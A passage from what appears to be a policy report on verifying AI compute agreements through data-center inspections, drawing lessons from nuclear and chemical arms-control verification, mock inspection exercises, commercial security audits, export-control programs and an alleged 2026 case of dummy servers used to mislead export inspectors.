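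The covers also raised suspicions about where the centrifuges came from. Squassoni and Fite mention persistent rumors that Brazil was hiding technology it had acquired covertly from abroad, possibly a German or Pakistani design. Brazil said that the technology was entirely its own. Even if inspectors had checked every pipe, they would have learned what the machines produced, not where they came from. Covers on AI servers could raise the same doubt if the visiting state suspected the host of smuggling in the chips.

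A deal with Brazil also risked setting a precedent. During the talks, the Wisconsin Project's *Brazil’s Nuclear Puzzle* (2004) warned that Iran and any other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that built an enrichment plant could claim whatever terms Brazil got. An agency that inspects many countries has to consider whether it would accept the same covers from a host it trusts much less.

### Counting covered warheads

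The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to count each other's nuclear warheads without seeing them uncovered. START, signed in 1991, and New START, in force from 2011 to February 2026, limited the warheads on long-range missiles. One missile can carry several reentry vehicles, the cone-shaped shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The shells' appearance and mounting can reveal something about the weapon's design, so the inspected country could cover them.

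START assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, and inspectors checked that the missile they chose carried no more than that. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. When a team arrived at a missile base, the host declared the number on every deployed missile there before the team chose one to inspect, so the host had to get every number right.

The rules allowed covers to hide the details of reentry vehicles, but not to prevent inspectors from counting them. The two sides still argued over particular covers. During START, the United States complained that some Russian covers, and the way crews fitted them, kept its inspectors from confirming that a missile carried no more than its assigned number of reentry vehicles. A large, loose cover, for example, can hide the gap between two objects, so inspectors cannot be sure whether they are looking at one or two. An AI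 agreement that allowed covers would need to specify which ones are acceptable, and a mock inspection could test them on real racks.

Some objects on a missile contain no warhead but might look like reentry vehicles under a cover. If the host declared such an object non-nuclear, New START let inspectors check it with a neutron detector. Plutonium gives off neutrons continuously, so a reading no higher than the natural background supports the host's claim. It does not prove the claim, since shielding can absorb neutrons and highly enriched uranium emits very few. But the test revealed nothing about the design of a real warhead, because inspectors used it only on objects the host said were not warheads.

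Inspectors did not need to prove that the other covered objects were warheads, because under an upper limit the host gains nothing by passing off an empty shell as a warhead. The shell uses up part of its allowance. An agreement that capped AI chips could use the same rule and count every covered server as full of chips unless the host showed otherwise. The rule would not work for an agreement to shut chips down or hand them over, because a host would then gain by presenting empty boxes as real servers.

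Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that on-site inspections under these treaties mostly involved simple measurement. He finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those of START and New START, and says they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. That is a good record, although it can't include cheating that nobody discovered.

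### Whether chips leave similar traces

Inspectors at a centrifuge plant check the boundary of the hall and the flow of uranium across it, and inspectors at a missile base check the number of warheads on a missile. Neither group needs to see the secret, because a violation would change something they can see or measure. A rearranged cascade needs different piping and produces uranium with a different composition, and an extra warhead takes up space on the missile. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation.

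AI chips are neither radioactive nor especially large, so inspectors learn less from counting covered servers than from counting covered warheads. At the example site, inspectors might count 3,072 boxes of the declared size and multiply by eight chips per box to get 24,576 chips. But if one box in five held 16 chips, the site would have about 29,500. The denser boxes would need more power and cooling, which inspectors might be able to measure. Inspectors could also choose a few boxes and ask the host to open them. Either way, they would need to agree with the host on what a standard server looks like and how much power it draws, and to update that description as designs change.

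Checking a boundary is more promising for verifying cluster configuration, because cables between halls have to pass through walls or ducts. Without looking inside any servers, inspectors could compare these openings with a drawing and seal the unused ones, much as they do with pipes at an enrichment plant.

The type of work the chips do is much harder to check in this way. To enrich uranium further, an operator has to change the plumbing or run the gas through again, but a data center operator can switch a hall from serving customers to training a model with a few commands, and the cables and servers stay the same. Inspectors also can't balance the data going in and out as they balance uranium, because a computer can easily copy or delete data. The nearest equivalent is chip time. The example site's host could be required to account for all 589,824 chip-hours a day (24,576 chips × 24 hours),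 but the inspectors would still need evidence that the account was true.

Visiting data centers as often as nuclear sites would also leave large gaps. If inspectors arrived at random times, on average four times a year, a 54-day training run (the period Meta logged for Llama 3) would have about a 55% chance of ending without a visit. With twelve visits a year, the chance would be about 17%. Environmental samples may still expose a violation in a centrifuge hall after the operator has restored the pipes, but inspectors who reached a data hall after the run would have to rely mostly on the host's own records.

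## Mock inspections in which the host plays a part

The published accounts of the chemical weapons trials describe real sites with real secrets, but no planted violation. Two later programs relied much more on invented scenarios. Britain and Norway made up two countries, a treaty and a bomb to practice verifying the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead. The organization that would inspect suspected nuclear tests stages whole inspections in which one team plays the accused government. The planners of both programs were fairly frank about what went wrong.

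### Torland and Luvania

The UK-Norway Initiative began in 2007. Its Norwegian researchers wanted to know how a country without nuclear weapons could help confirm that a nuclear power was disarming. British experts could not show them a warhead, because that would have breached both countries' obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Instead, the two countries swapped roles in an exercise in Norway, which their governments describe in *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010). Norwegians played Torland, a nuclear power, and the British played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive form of cobalt, instead of plutonium. VERTIC, a London research group, observed the exercise and published its own account, *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010).

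In the script, Torland has declared its last ten bombs of a type called Odin and invites Luvania to verify that Torland takes one apart. The inspectors made a first visit in December 2008 to learn the layout and agree on what they could do there. They returned in June 2009 for the dismantlement, which took several days. Their main task was to keep track of the bomb's core from the first sealed container to the final store.

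The access plan settled less than either side had thought. In June the teams still had to negotiate over building drawings, serial numbers, photographs of inspectors at work, measurements of the weapon, and which surfaces seals could be attached to. Torland made concessions where no secret was at risk, but it became less flexible as the inspectors kept asking for things outside the plan.

The inspectors had an office in a low-security area, where they could use their own equipment. To go further, they gave up their phones and watches, walked through a metal detector, and pretended to change into clothes supplied by the host. Escorts kept them out of marked zones, and shrouds hid sensitive objects. They took notes in numbered notepads, which Torland's staff collected and read at the exit. The host also supplied all the measuring equipment, which its staff operated while the inspectors watched.

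The inspectors could not watch the bomb being dismantled, so they tried to make sure that nothing radioactive entered or left the room unnoticed. They swept the room with gamma and neutron detectors, put seals inside it, and checked people, equipment and containers on the way in and out. To stop the host from replacing its own seals with duplicates, they added glitter set in adhesive, which forms a random pattern that is hard to copy. They photographed each pattern and later, in their office, flicked back and forth between the images to spot any change.

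After each stage of the work, one container supposedly held the core. The inspectors checked that container with an information barrier and all the others with ordinary detectors. Any container that showed no radioactivity could leave.

### A box with two lights

The information barrier consisted of a radiation detector and a box of electronics. The box compared the gamma rays from a container with those expected from the declared material. It then showed a green light if they matched, or a red light if they didn't or there was too little material, and deleted the data. During the exercise, the inspectors used it four times and got a green light each time.

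A device rigged to always show green would have produced the same four results. Britain and Norway therefore designed the device together, and each built one prototype from ordinary commercial parts that both sides could examine. The host could also swap parts at the inspectors' request and let them take the originals away to check.

Replacing cobalt with plutonium took several more years. According to a later report by the two governments, *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2015), the developers tested the device on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, modified it, and tested it again in 2014. It now checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. A green light would indicate weapons-grade material without revealing the exact composition, which a host may regard as secret. The team also wrote the software in two programming languages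 to see which would be easier for the parties to authenticate. After eight years of work, the governments still described the device as a research tool and said several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection.

An information barrier for AI chips would need the same kind of joint design, once its developers had agreed on what to measure.

### What each side found

Luvania's inspectors reported "a high degree of confidence" that the declared objects had gone through the dismantlement, and they called Torland's cooperation exemplary. Torland was satisfied that it had protected its secrets. The same report, however, lists many faults:

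- Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly.
- Torland needed some of its covered tools for the work, so the inspectors could not seal them. The covers could have hidden shielded radioactive material.
- The inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, so some of them could have taken measurements unsupervised.
- Nobody authenticated the equipment that the host supplied.

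The planners also identified several moments when Torland could have diverted material or faked a measurement.

More fundamentally, none of the measures could show that the object was an Odin bomb. A green light meant only that the container held the declared radioactive material, so a lump of that material in an empty casing would also have passed. The planners call this the initialization problem. Seals and cameras can show that an object has not changed since inspectors first checked it, but the first check has to establish what the object is. AI servers raise the same problem, because a seal can show that a server has stayed closed since the last visit but not that it contained eight working chips when the inspector sealed it.

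### The same host, less helpful

An exercise may make a procedure look better than it is if everyone taking part wants the procedure to work. In Norway, the planners had told both teams to treat the inspection as collaborative, and they knew that the buildings were not high-security facilities. So in December 2010 they ran a harder exercise, which they describe in *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2012), at a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. This time the British played Torland. The planners told them to put security first, act as though they had little experience of inspections, and respond to requests rather than offer help.

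The Norwegian inspectors spent the first day negotiating. They had expected a full briefing and drawings of the buildings, but Torland refused to release any maps because it regarded the layout as part of the site's physical protection. It also banned GPS readings. It would not explain how the weapon's container was built, so the inspectors could not judge whether a seal or radiation detector would work on it.

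Torland allowed two visits of up to 75 minutes, with four inspectors each time. It cited safety rules on explosives and radiation, but the planners acknowledge that short visits by small groups also suited the host because they were easier to control. The inspectors could not easily tell how much of the limit was for safety rather than convenience.

On the second day, the inspectors lost much of their time to a misunderstanding over the word "facility". They thought the 75 minutes applied only to the room that held the container, but Torland meant the whole building, including the area where visitors changed into protective clothing. Once inside, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways and could not approach the walls, so they could not work out how someone might smuggle material out.

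The two visits gave the team at most 600 inspector-minutes (2 × 4 × 75). At the example site, that would be about 35 seconds for each of the 1,024 servers in one hall, before subtracting time for changing clothes.

The teams partly solved the problem of equipment supplied by the host. The inspectors picked two sets of seals at random from Torland's stock, so Torland could not know which seals they would test. They took one set away for destructive testing. Torland carried the other set in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight until the staff used the seals. But both sides lost sight of the bag at some points, which would have given a cheating host a chance to swap the seals.

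The inspectors achieved the formal aims of the visit but had little confidence in what they had learned. The planners concluded that a cooperative host makes an inspection easier and raises confidence in it. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because the players, the building and the amount of information also changed. Neither published account describes Torland as cheating, yet inspectors reported favorably when it was helpful and were doubtful when it was guarded, so their confidence was not a reliable measure of compliance.

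The 2015 report addresses this problem by distinguishing trust from confidence. It uses King's College London's definitions, in which trust is a belief about the other side's motives and confidence is a judgment based on evidence. It warns that people may mistake one for the other as they get to know each other. The teams in Norway had become friendlier over the week. King's College London and the initiative then designed exercises for students to study how trust and technical information affect inspectors' conclusions. They ran six of these exercises between 2013 and 2015, with students from countries including Egypt, Russia and the United States.

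Friendliness still has some practical value, since the report says informal discussion can help when something unexpected happens during a visit. But the two governments recommend written procedures that do not depend on either side's mood, and they advise against leaving major negotiations until the inspectors arrive. The United States and Britain took a similar approach in a 2010 and 2011 exercise. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) reports that the two sides first negotiated which equipment to use and then agreed on detailed procedures before the final monitoring visit.

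### A staged nuclear test in Jordan

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been open for signature since 1996, but it is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. No state can request an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, so its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, can only rehearse inspections. Its largest rehearsals are called Integrated Field Exercises. The first took place in Kazakhstan in 2008 and the second in Jordan from 3 November to 9 December 2014. According to the CTBTO (2014), the second took four years to prepare, used 150 tonnes of equipment, and received contributions in kind worth $10 million.

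*Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby 2015) gives the fullest account of the Jordan exercise. In the script, monitoring stations record a seismic event and then detect radioactive xenon coming from the fictional state of Maridia. Its neighbor Alluvia requests an inspection. Maridia says that the seismic event was an earthquake and that the xenon came from a plant that makes medical isotopes.

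The inspection team had 40 members and 1,000 square kilometers to search. About 25 people played the Maridian side, fewer than a real government would send, so many of them had several jobs. Their task, according to *Scientists get set for simulated nuclear inspection* (2014), was to mislead the inspectors. A control team checked that both sides stayed within the scenario, an evaluation team assessed the exercise, and a management team ran it. Each group that went into the field included someone from all five teams, and colors showed which team each person belonged to.

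The inspectors started with the least intrusive methods, such as helicopter flights and satellite images, and marked 29 areas of interest on their maps. Within ten days they were concentrating on two. In one, they noticed newly laid stones at the end of a short dirt road, in front of a locked door in a hillside. They asked permission to draw air from behind the door and took the sample back for analysis.

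A host that wants to slow an inspection can use even a small mistake by an inspector. In one mock inspection, an inspector was wiping a pipe for traces when its cap came off in his hand. The senior representative of Maridia, the host, demanded an explanation and threatened to keep the team away from the site if it happened again. The inspector said that the hinge was broken. The timing was bad for the inspectors, who wanted to bring in two large drilling machines the next day. Maridia said that permission for such equipment usually took three weeks, and it delayed the machines by a few days.

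The other area was an old quarry. When Maridia noticed the team's interest, it declared a restricted site there and cited security risks. Mackby explains that the treaty lets a host close off four square kilometers in this way. That is 0.4% of the inspection area in Jordan, but an AI agreement that allowed the same four square kilometers would let hosts close most data centers completely.

Despite the restriction, the inspectors could still see a pipe with wires coming out of it, cracked buildings, and freshly plowed land beside the site. Satellite photographs showed that someone had improved the road since September. Maridia may also have looked guilty because it closed the site only after the inspectors had shown interest. A host with a legitimate secret would do better to list its sensitive areas beforehand, as the IAEA's Additional Protocol allows.

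When the drilling machines reached the quarry area, the team collected gas from the soil and found xenon and argon isotopes. An expert told Mackby that these could be strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. Maridia continued to deny a test and said the radioactive iodine the team also found came from a spill during a groundwater study. On 6 December both sides signed a document setting out the preliminary findings. The document did not include a finding of guilt, because under the treaty the member states make that judgment.

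### What the evaluators could conclude

The organizers shortened the inspection to 30 days, while the treaty allows up to 130, and cut the first phase from 25 days to ten. This made delaying tactics more effective, since three lost days are a tenth of a 30-day inspection but only about 2% of a 130-day one. It also spared the inspectors some of the difficulty of a long search, during which radioactive evidence would fade (half of any xenon-133 decays in a little over five days). Charles Carrigan, an American physicist who played a leading member of the Maridian team, complained that there was too little time to use all the available techniques properly.

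The CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* reports that John Walker, the head of the evaluation team, cautiously called the exercise successful "on its own terms" and an improvement on the one in Kazakhstan. Its aims were mainly technical. The CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14)* lists them as testing every phase of an inspection, 15 of the treaty's 17 inspection techniques, and new systems for communications and transport. An exercise can achieve all of these aims without showing that inspectors would usually catch a cheating state.

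Participants in a later workshop on preparing for real inspections noted that reviews of the Kazakhstan exercise had also identified many elements that still needed development (*Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16*). The organization held smaller build-up exercises before Jordan to work on such problems, and Walker said the 2014 exercise improved on those as well.

The third exercise was planned for Sri Lanka in 2025 but did not take place. The CTBTO had approved the country as host (*Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*), and in January 2025 Sri Lanka's defense ministry was still preparing for the exercise and expected it to bring in more than 10 million euros (*Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise*, 2025). In November 2025 the CTBTO (2025) announced that Namibia would host the third exercise from 10 October to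 20 November 2026.

The preparations for 2025 included a three-week build-up exercise in Hungary. Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024) reports that 40 people played inspectors there and searched an area of 382 square kilometers.

About 250 experts went to Namibia, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in Chernenko's interview *It Worries Me When States Allow for a Return to Nuclear Testing* (2026) that a group of experts wrote the scenario and placed physical evidence in the landscape, without using any nuclear material. He said other participants played the inspectors, the inspected state and the states that had requested the inspection. If the evaluation follows the pattern of 2014, the detailed lessons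 will take about a year.

### Who should know the script

An exercise with planted evidence needs at least three separate groups. The inspectors must not know what the planners have hidden. The host's players need to know enough to protect their secrets and, if the script requires it, to mislead the inspectors. The controllers must know the whole scenario so they can supply evidence when the inspectors look in the right place and step in when a player departs from the script.

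Controllers also have to distinguish scripted obstacles from real ones. In Jordan, the team needed permission from actual landowners to install equipment, and the Maridian representative also cited landowners' objections when the inspectors asked to visit another location. If controllers don't record which objections are real, evaluators may blame the procedure for a problem with the venue, or overlook a tactic that worked. The Kazakhstan exercise kept the real and invented hosts separate. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, about 50 people from Kazakhstan provided transport and other support, while another team played the inspected state, Arcania.

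The evaluators should be separate from the controllers too, because people who have written a scenario are likely to judge it favorably. Peter Sankey, who helped create the Jordan scenario, told Mackby during the exercise that it was going well and showed "dramatic progress" since 2008. He may have been right, but that judgment would be more convincing from an evaluator who had not helped write the scenario.

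As with the chemical weapons trials, an exercise in which the host hides only legitimate secrets cannot show how often inspectors would miss a violation. The UK-Norway planners noticed opportunities for cheating but questioned whether a real host would risk using them, since nobody could have foreseen these opportunities and they were unlikely to recur. That argument is plausible for a government with a lot to lose, but the exercise did not test it. A host concealment team (players told to hide an agreed violation) could test it by looking for such opportunities and trying to use them.

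Planting a violation creates a different problem, because inspectors can guess it is there. The 40 experts in Jordan must have suspected that nobody would spend four years preparing an exercise with nothing to find. A locked door in a hillside looks more suspicious to people who expect planted clues. And if every exercise contains a violation, a team that always reports one will never be wrong, so the organizers cannot learn how often inspectors would accuse an innocent host.

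The remedy is to run the exercise several times, with a guilty host in some runs and an innocent one in others, without telling the inspectors which. The innocent host should sometimes be uncooperative, as Torland was in 2010, so that inspectors cannot treat secrecy as proof of guilt. Large field exercises are too expensive to repeat this often, and the CTBTO has organized only three in 18 years. Even a five-day warhead exercise at Jülich in Germany in 2022 took "thousands of working hours" to prepare and run, according to its organizers in the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV). The student exercises, with six runs in about two years, are a more practical model for measuring how often inspectors are right, although students may behave differently from professional inspectors. An AI data center rehearsal could use many small runs in a single mock hall to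 measure accuracy, and keep the full-scale exercise for testing whether all the parts of the procedure work together.

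## Audits and regulatory inspections that data centers already accept

Planners of a mock inspection of an AI data center could borrow some procedures from existing audits, because operators of large data centers already let auditors in every year. Most of these audits reassure customers that the operator is looking after their data. More recently, the European Union and the United States each created a regime that allows officials to inspect data centers, although the United States has since abolished its own.

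### The audits that customers ask for

A cloud company with thousands of customers hires one auditor and shows the result to all of them, because it would not want each customer to inspect its buildings. In the United States, the result is usually a SOC 2 report, which an independent accounting firm writes using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria cover security and, if the company chooses, other subjects such as confidentiality and availability. A Type I report assesses the design of the company's controls on a single date. A Type II report also assesses whether the controls worked over a period, commonly six to twelve months.

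A control is a routine safeguard, such as a rule that a manager must approve every visitor to a data hall. To test that rule, the auditor picks names from a list of visitors during the audit period and asks for their approvals. On site, the auditor checks that the doors, cameras and visitor desk work as the company described, and may compare the list of people with access badges against the staff list. Much of the other evidence is system settings, screenshots and work orders that employees provide on request. The auditor does not need to see model weights or read customers' files.

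Suppose the auditor tests 25 of a year's 1,000 visits for approval. If one visit in ten lacked approval, the sample would include at least one unapproved visit about 93% of the time. But if only one visit all year lacked approval, the auditor would miss it 97.5% of the time. Sampling is good enough for customers who want to know whether the guards usually follow the rule, but it is poor protection against a host that broke the rule once on purpose, especially since the host also supplies the list of visits. Auditors check that such lists are complete, for example by watching an employee extract them from the badge system, but a dishonest host could have deleted the entry beforehand.

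The finished SOC 2 report describes the company's systems and lists each test and its result, including failures, so companies normally share it only with customers and other parties who agree to keep it confidential. Amazon Web Services, for example, distributes its SOC 2 reports through an online portal on those terms. A company can also ask for a shorter SOC 3 report, which leaves out the individual tests and can be published.

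ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification chooses and pays a certification body, which a national accreditation agency normally supervises. The auditors first review the company's documents, then visit to see whether employees follow them. They return at least once a year and repeat the full audit every three years. The company can publish the certificate but usually keeps the audit report private. It also proposes the scope of the audit, so a certificate may cover only one service or building.

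ISO/IEC 27006, a companion standard for certification bodies, treats secrets much as managed access does. Before the audit, the company must identify any relevant records it considers too sensitive to show. The auditors then decide whether they can do their job without those records. If they can't, the audit does not go ahead until the company arranges suitable access. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such rule for a dispute over a locked room. Giving auditors the final decision is easier when the company has asked for the certificate and can withdraw.

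FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving the cloud services that federal agencies use. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The cloud company chooses and pays the assessor, but must pick a firm that the program recognizes. At the strictest level, the traditional assessment covers about 400 controls from a catalog that NIST publishes. The assessors interview staff, examine equipment and settings, and try to break into the system. Agencies can read the full results in a restricted repository. The company then reports on its vulnerabilities every month and is reassessed every year. Since 2025 the program has been developing a faster route that relies more on automated evidence.

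FedRAMP is the most adversarial of these audits because the assessors try to break in. But they are imitating an attacker who wants to harm the company, so the company has good reason to help them find weak points.

### Inspecting cloud companies on behalf of banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses the risk that a failure at one technology supplier could disrupt many banks at once. Three European authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly oversee the suppliers they consider critical. On 18 November 2025 they published their first list, which has 19 suppliers. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the list includes the largest cloud companies as well as data center and network providers. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google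 Cloud and Microsoft, and PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP.

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then assessed how important and replaceable each supplier was. They therefore did not rely on suppliers to declare themselves. A treaty organization could likewise compare a host's declaration with the records of chip sellers and electricity companies, which might point to a site the host left out.

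DORA lets the inspectors enter a designated company's premises and examine any system that contributes to its services for financial firms. They normally give reasonable notice, but they can arrive without it in an emergency or if a warning would defeat the purpose of the visit. They may also seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. Under an AI agreement, a similar power to seal records would let inspectors secure the scheduler logs while access is still being negotiated.

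A company that refuses to cooperate faces daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. National authorities can also require banks to end their contracts with it. Outside the EU, an inspection requires the company's consent and the local authorities must not object, so a European inspector has no right to enter a data center in Virginia, even if a European bank depends on it.

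The regime remains in force. When the authorities published the list, ESMA described the examinations as "upcoming", so by late 2026 the inspectors had at most about a year's experience with the designated companies. They assess how well a company manages technology risks, which they could do thoroughly without establishing how many AI chips it has.

### On-site reviews in exchange for chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of advanced AI chips, came closer to inspecting what an AI agreement would cover. In October 2024 it created the Data Center Validated End User program, under which an approved data center abroad could receive chips without a separate license for each export. The rule in the Federal Register (2024) set these conditions:

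- The data center had to report twice a year on its inventory of controlled items, when each arrived and who received it, how it was using its computing power, and what each customer used.
- It had to let US officials review its records, including on site.
- Its national government had to give the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology.

BIS expected only ten applications. Applicants had to accept some publicity, because BIS planned to list each approved data center by name and location in its published regulations.

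In January 2025 BIS added much more detailed guidelines as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader rule on AI exports. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces them. Approved companies had to report a chip count for each facility every February and August, and account for chips that had failed or been lost, damaged, moved or resold. They had to keep the supporting records for five years and have a FedRAMP-recognized assessor certify their security every year. BIS left much of the security checking to private auditors but kept the right to audit records and facilities itself.

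The duty to explain missing chips is useful because a host could otherwise report a smuggled chip as broken. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, the example site would replace about 55 chips between half-yearly reports (24,576 × 0.0045 ÷ 2). Other sites may have quite different failure rates, but a report of 1,000 broken chips would justify asking to see them.

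The amount of information BIS wanted also depended on the applicant. The January 2025 changes created a "universal" status for companies based in the United States or a close ally, and a "national" status for companies approved in a particular country. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, only applicants for national status had to supply a customer list and explain how they could show that the chips had not left the country. Both groups had to sign an agreement to on-site reviews by US officials.

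BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). In November 2026 it formally rescinded the rule, which it said "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The replacement took effect on 19 November and also abolished the Data Center Validated End User program (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). An older, general program for validated end users remains in place.

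The new rule puts more of the burden on chip suppliers. They need a license if they know a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the example site used H100s, the threshold would be 3% of its chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across separate sites whose networks let them operate as a single pool of computing power. Negotiators could adapt that definition for a limit on cluster size.

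Suppliers must also be able to show how the data center checks its customers. If the data center will not provide that information, the authorities presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data center that keeps its customers secret may therefore lose its supply of chips even if it has never refused an inspection.

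### How a treaty inspection differs

| | SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 | FedRAMP | DORA | Data Center Validated End User program (abolished) | Chemical weapons challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | The operator | The operator, from recognized firms | European authorities | US government | The OPCW, excluding citizens of the accuser and host |
| Notice | Dates agreed in advance | Dates agreed in advance | Reasonable notice, or none if it would defeat the purpose | On request, with no fixed period | Location given at least 12 hours before arrival |
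| Adversary assumed | Careless staff and outside attackers | Outside attackers and disloyal staff | Attackers, plus poor management | Anyone diverting chips or computing power | The host state |
| Evidence kept | Auditor's files and a confidential report | Full results, open to agencies | Copies of records, held by the authorities | Half-yearly reports; operator's records for five years | Inspectors' report to the OPCW and member states |
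| Consequence of refusal | No report or certificate | No approval for federal use | Fines and possible loss of customers | Loss of status and access to chips | A record of the refusal, which the Executive Council considers |

Commercial auditors depend on the company they audit for their fees and for next year's contract. Professional rules limit the resulting bias, and so does the company's own interest in finding weaknesses before an attacker does. But a state hiding a forbidden training run would gain from an audit that found nothing. It could also pressure a local auditor or order the operator to falsify its records, and the auditor would be unlikely to get help from the police.

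BIS had to consider deception by the operator, because its program was meant to stop chips from being diverted. It could also offer access to American chips, which foreign data centers wanted and could lose by refusing a review. That offer would give Washington much less leverage over a rival with its own chip industry. Even a strong incentive to comply does not guarantee honesty, and US prosecutors allege that smugglers used dummy servers to deceive export inspectors.

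### What inspectors could borrow

Treaty inspectors could use the visitor procedures almost unchanged. In its catalog, NIST already expects operators to check visitors' identities, escort them where necessary, and keep records of their visits. The Validated End User guidelines were stricter and prohibited unescorted access for anyone who had worked for the Chinese government. Under such a rule, Chinese inspectors could still enter with an escort, but the host would need enough escorts. In the Norwegian exercise, inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff.

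Escorts at a commercial site mainly protect the operator. A treaty would also have to give inspectors the right to see certain things, such as where a cable leaves a hall, and require a written record whenever an escort refused.

Most large operators also keep an asset register, a list of their equipment with its location and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald point out that ordinary export records show how many chips a company has received over time, while inspectors need to know how many are on site now. BIS's general recordkeeping rules do not require an inventory of chips on site, but the Validated End User program did. Malaysia may soon require a related disclosure. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Inspectors could check the two figures against each other.

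Auditors test an equipment register in two ways. They pick entries and look for the equipment, which can expose listed items that don't exist. They also pick equipment and look for the entries, which can expose items that the company left off the register. Under a cap on chips, inspectors would care most about the second test. They would need to choose the equipment themselves and get a copy of the register before the host knew their choices.

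Inspectors could read the register and other sensitive records in an evidence room, where visitors can examine documents but not take copies. FedRAMP's repository serves a similar purpose online. For a treaty inspection, an offline computer in a room at the site would be safer for the host. Both sides could seal the records there between visits, as the IAEA suggests for drawings at enrichment plants.

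The auditors' overall verdict is much less useful. If the operator had left one of the example site's three halls out of the scope, inspectors would learn nothing about that hall from a clean SOC 2 report on the other two. The report might still help them plan a visit by showing which doors, logs and systems the operator claims to have.

There is a good economic case for building on these audits. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed combining chips' existing ability to prove their identity and security settings with verifiable access controls and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could view. Customers and regulators would have reasons to want this even without a treaty, so it could be in place before governments agreed on anything. Aarne's main condition is that someone write precise standards first, because governments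 can't require or negotiate over an undefined system. Avellar and Grunewald similarly think export checks could be a trial for verifying compliance with later AI agreements.

They also suggest that BIS could accredit private auditors to inspect chips, because the agency has too few resources to do all the work itself. No such system exists yet. Private auditors could also help with a treaty, but the host should not choose them. DORA offers a better arrangement, in which companies pay fees toward the cost of oversight but the authorities decide who inspects them. Two rival states could agree on a list of qualified auditors and let the visiting side pick from it.

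Experience with audits may also help a dishonest host. Large operators employ people who gather evidence for auditors and prepare staff for their questions, so these employees know which records auditors usually request and which rooms they seldom enter. The organizers of a mock inspection should recruit some of them for the host concealment team.

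## The alleged use of dummy servers to deceive export inspectors

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. The men allegedly used thousands of non-working replicas to convince inspectors that the servers were still in Southeast Asia. Unlike the hosts in the chemical weapons trials and the warhead exercises, they allegedly had a real violation to hide. One has pleaded guilty, one denies the charges, and one is at large.

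### What prosecutors allege

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the charges on 19 March in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for the company's own use.

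Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say it had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China without the export license that US law requires. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

The size of these orders worried Super Micro's compliance staff, who put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1 bought more, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of helping to control access during audits, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

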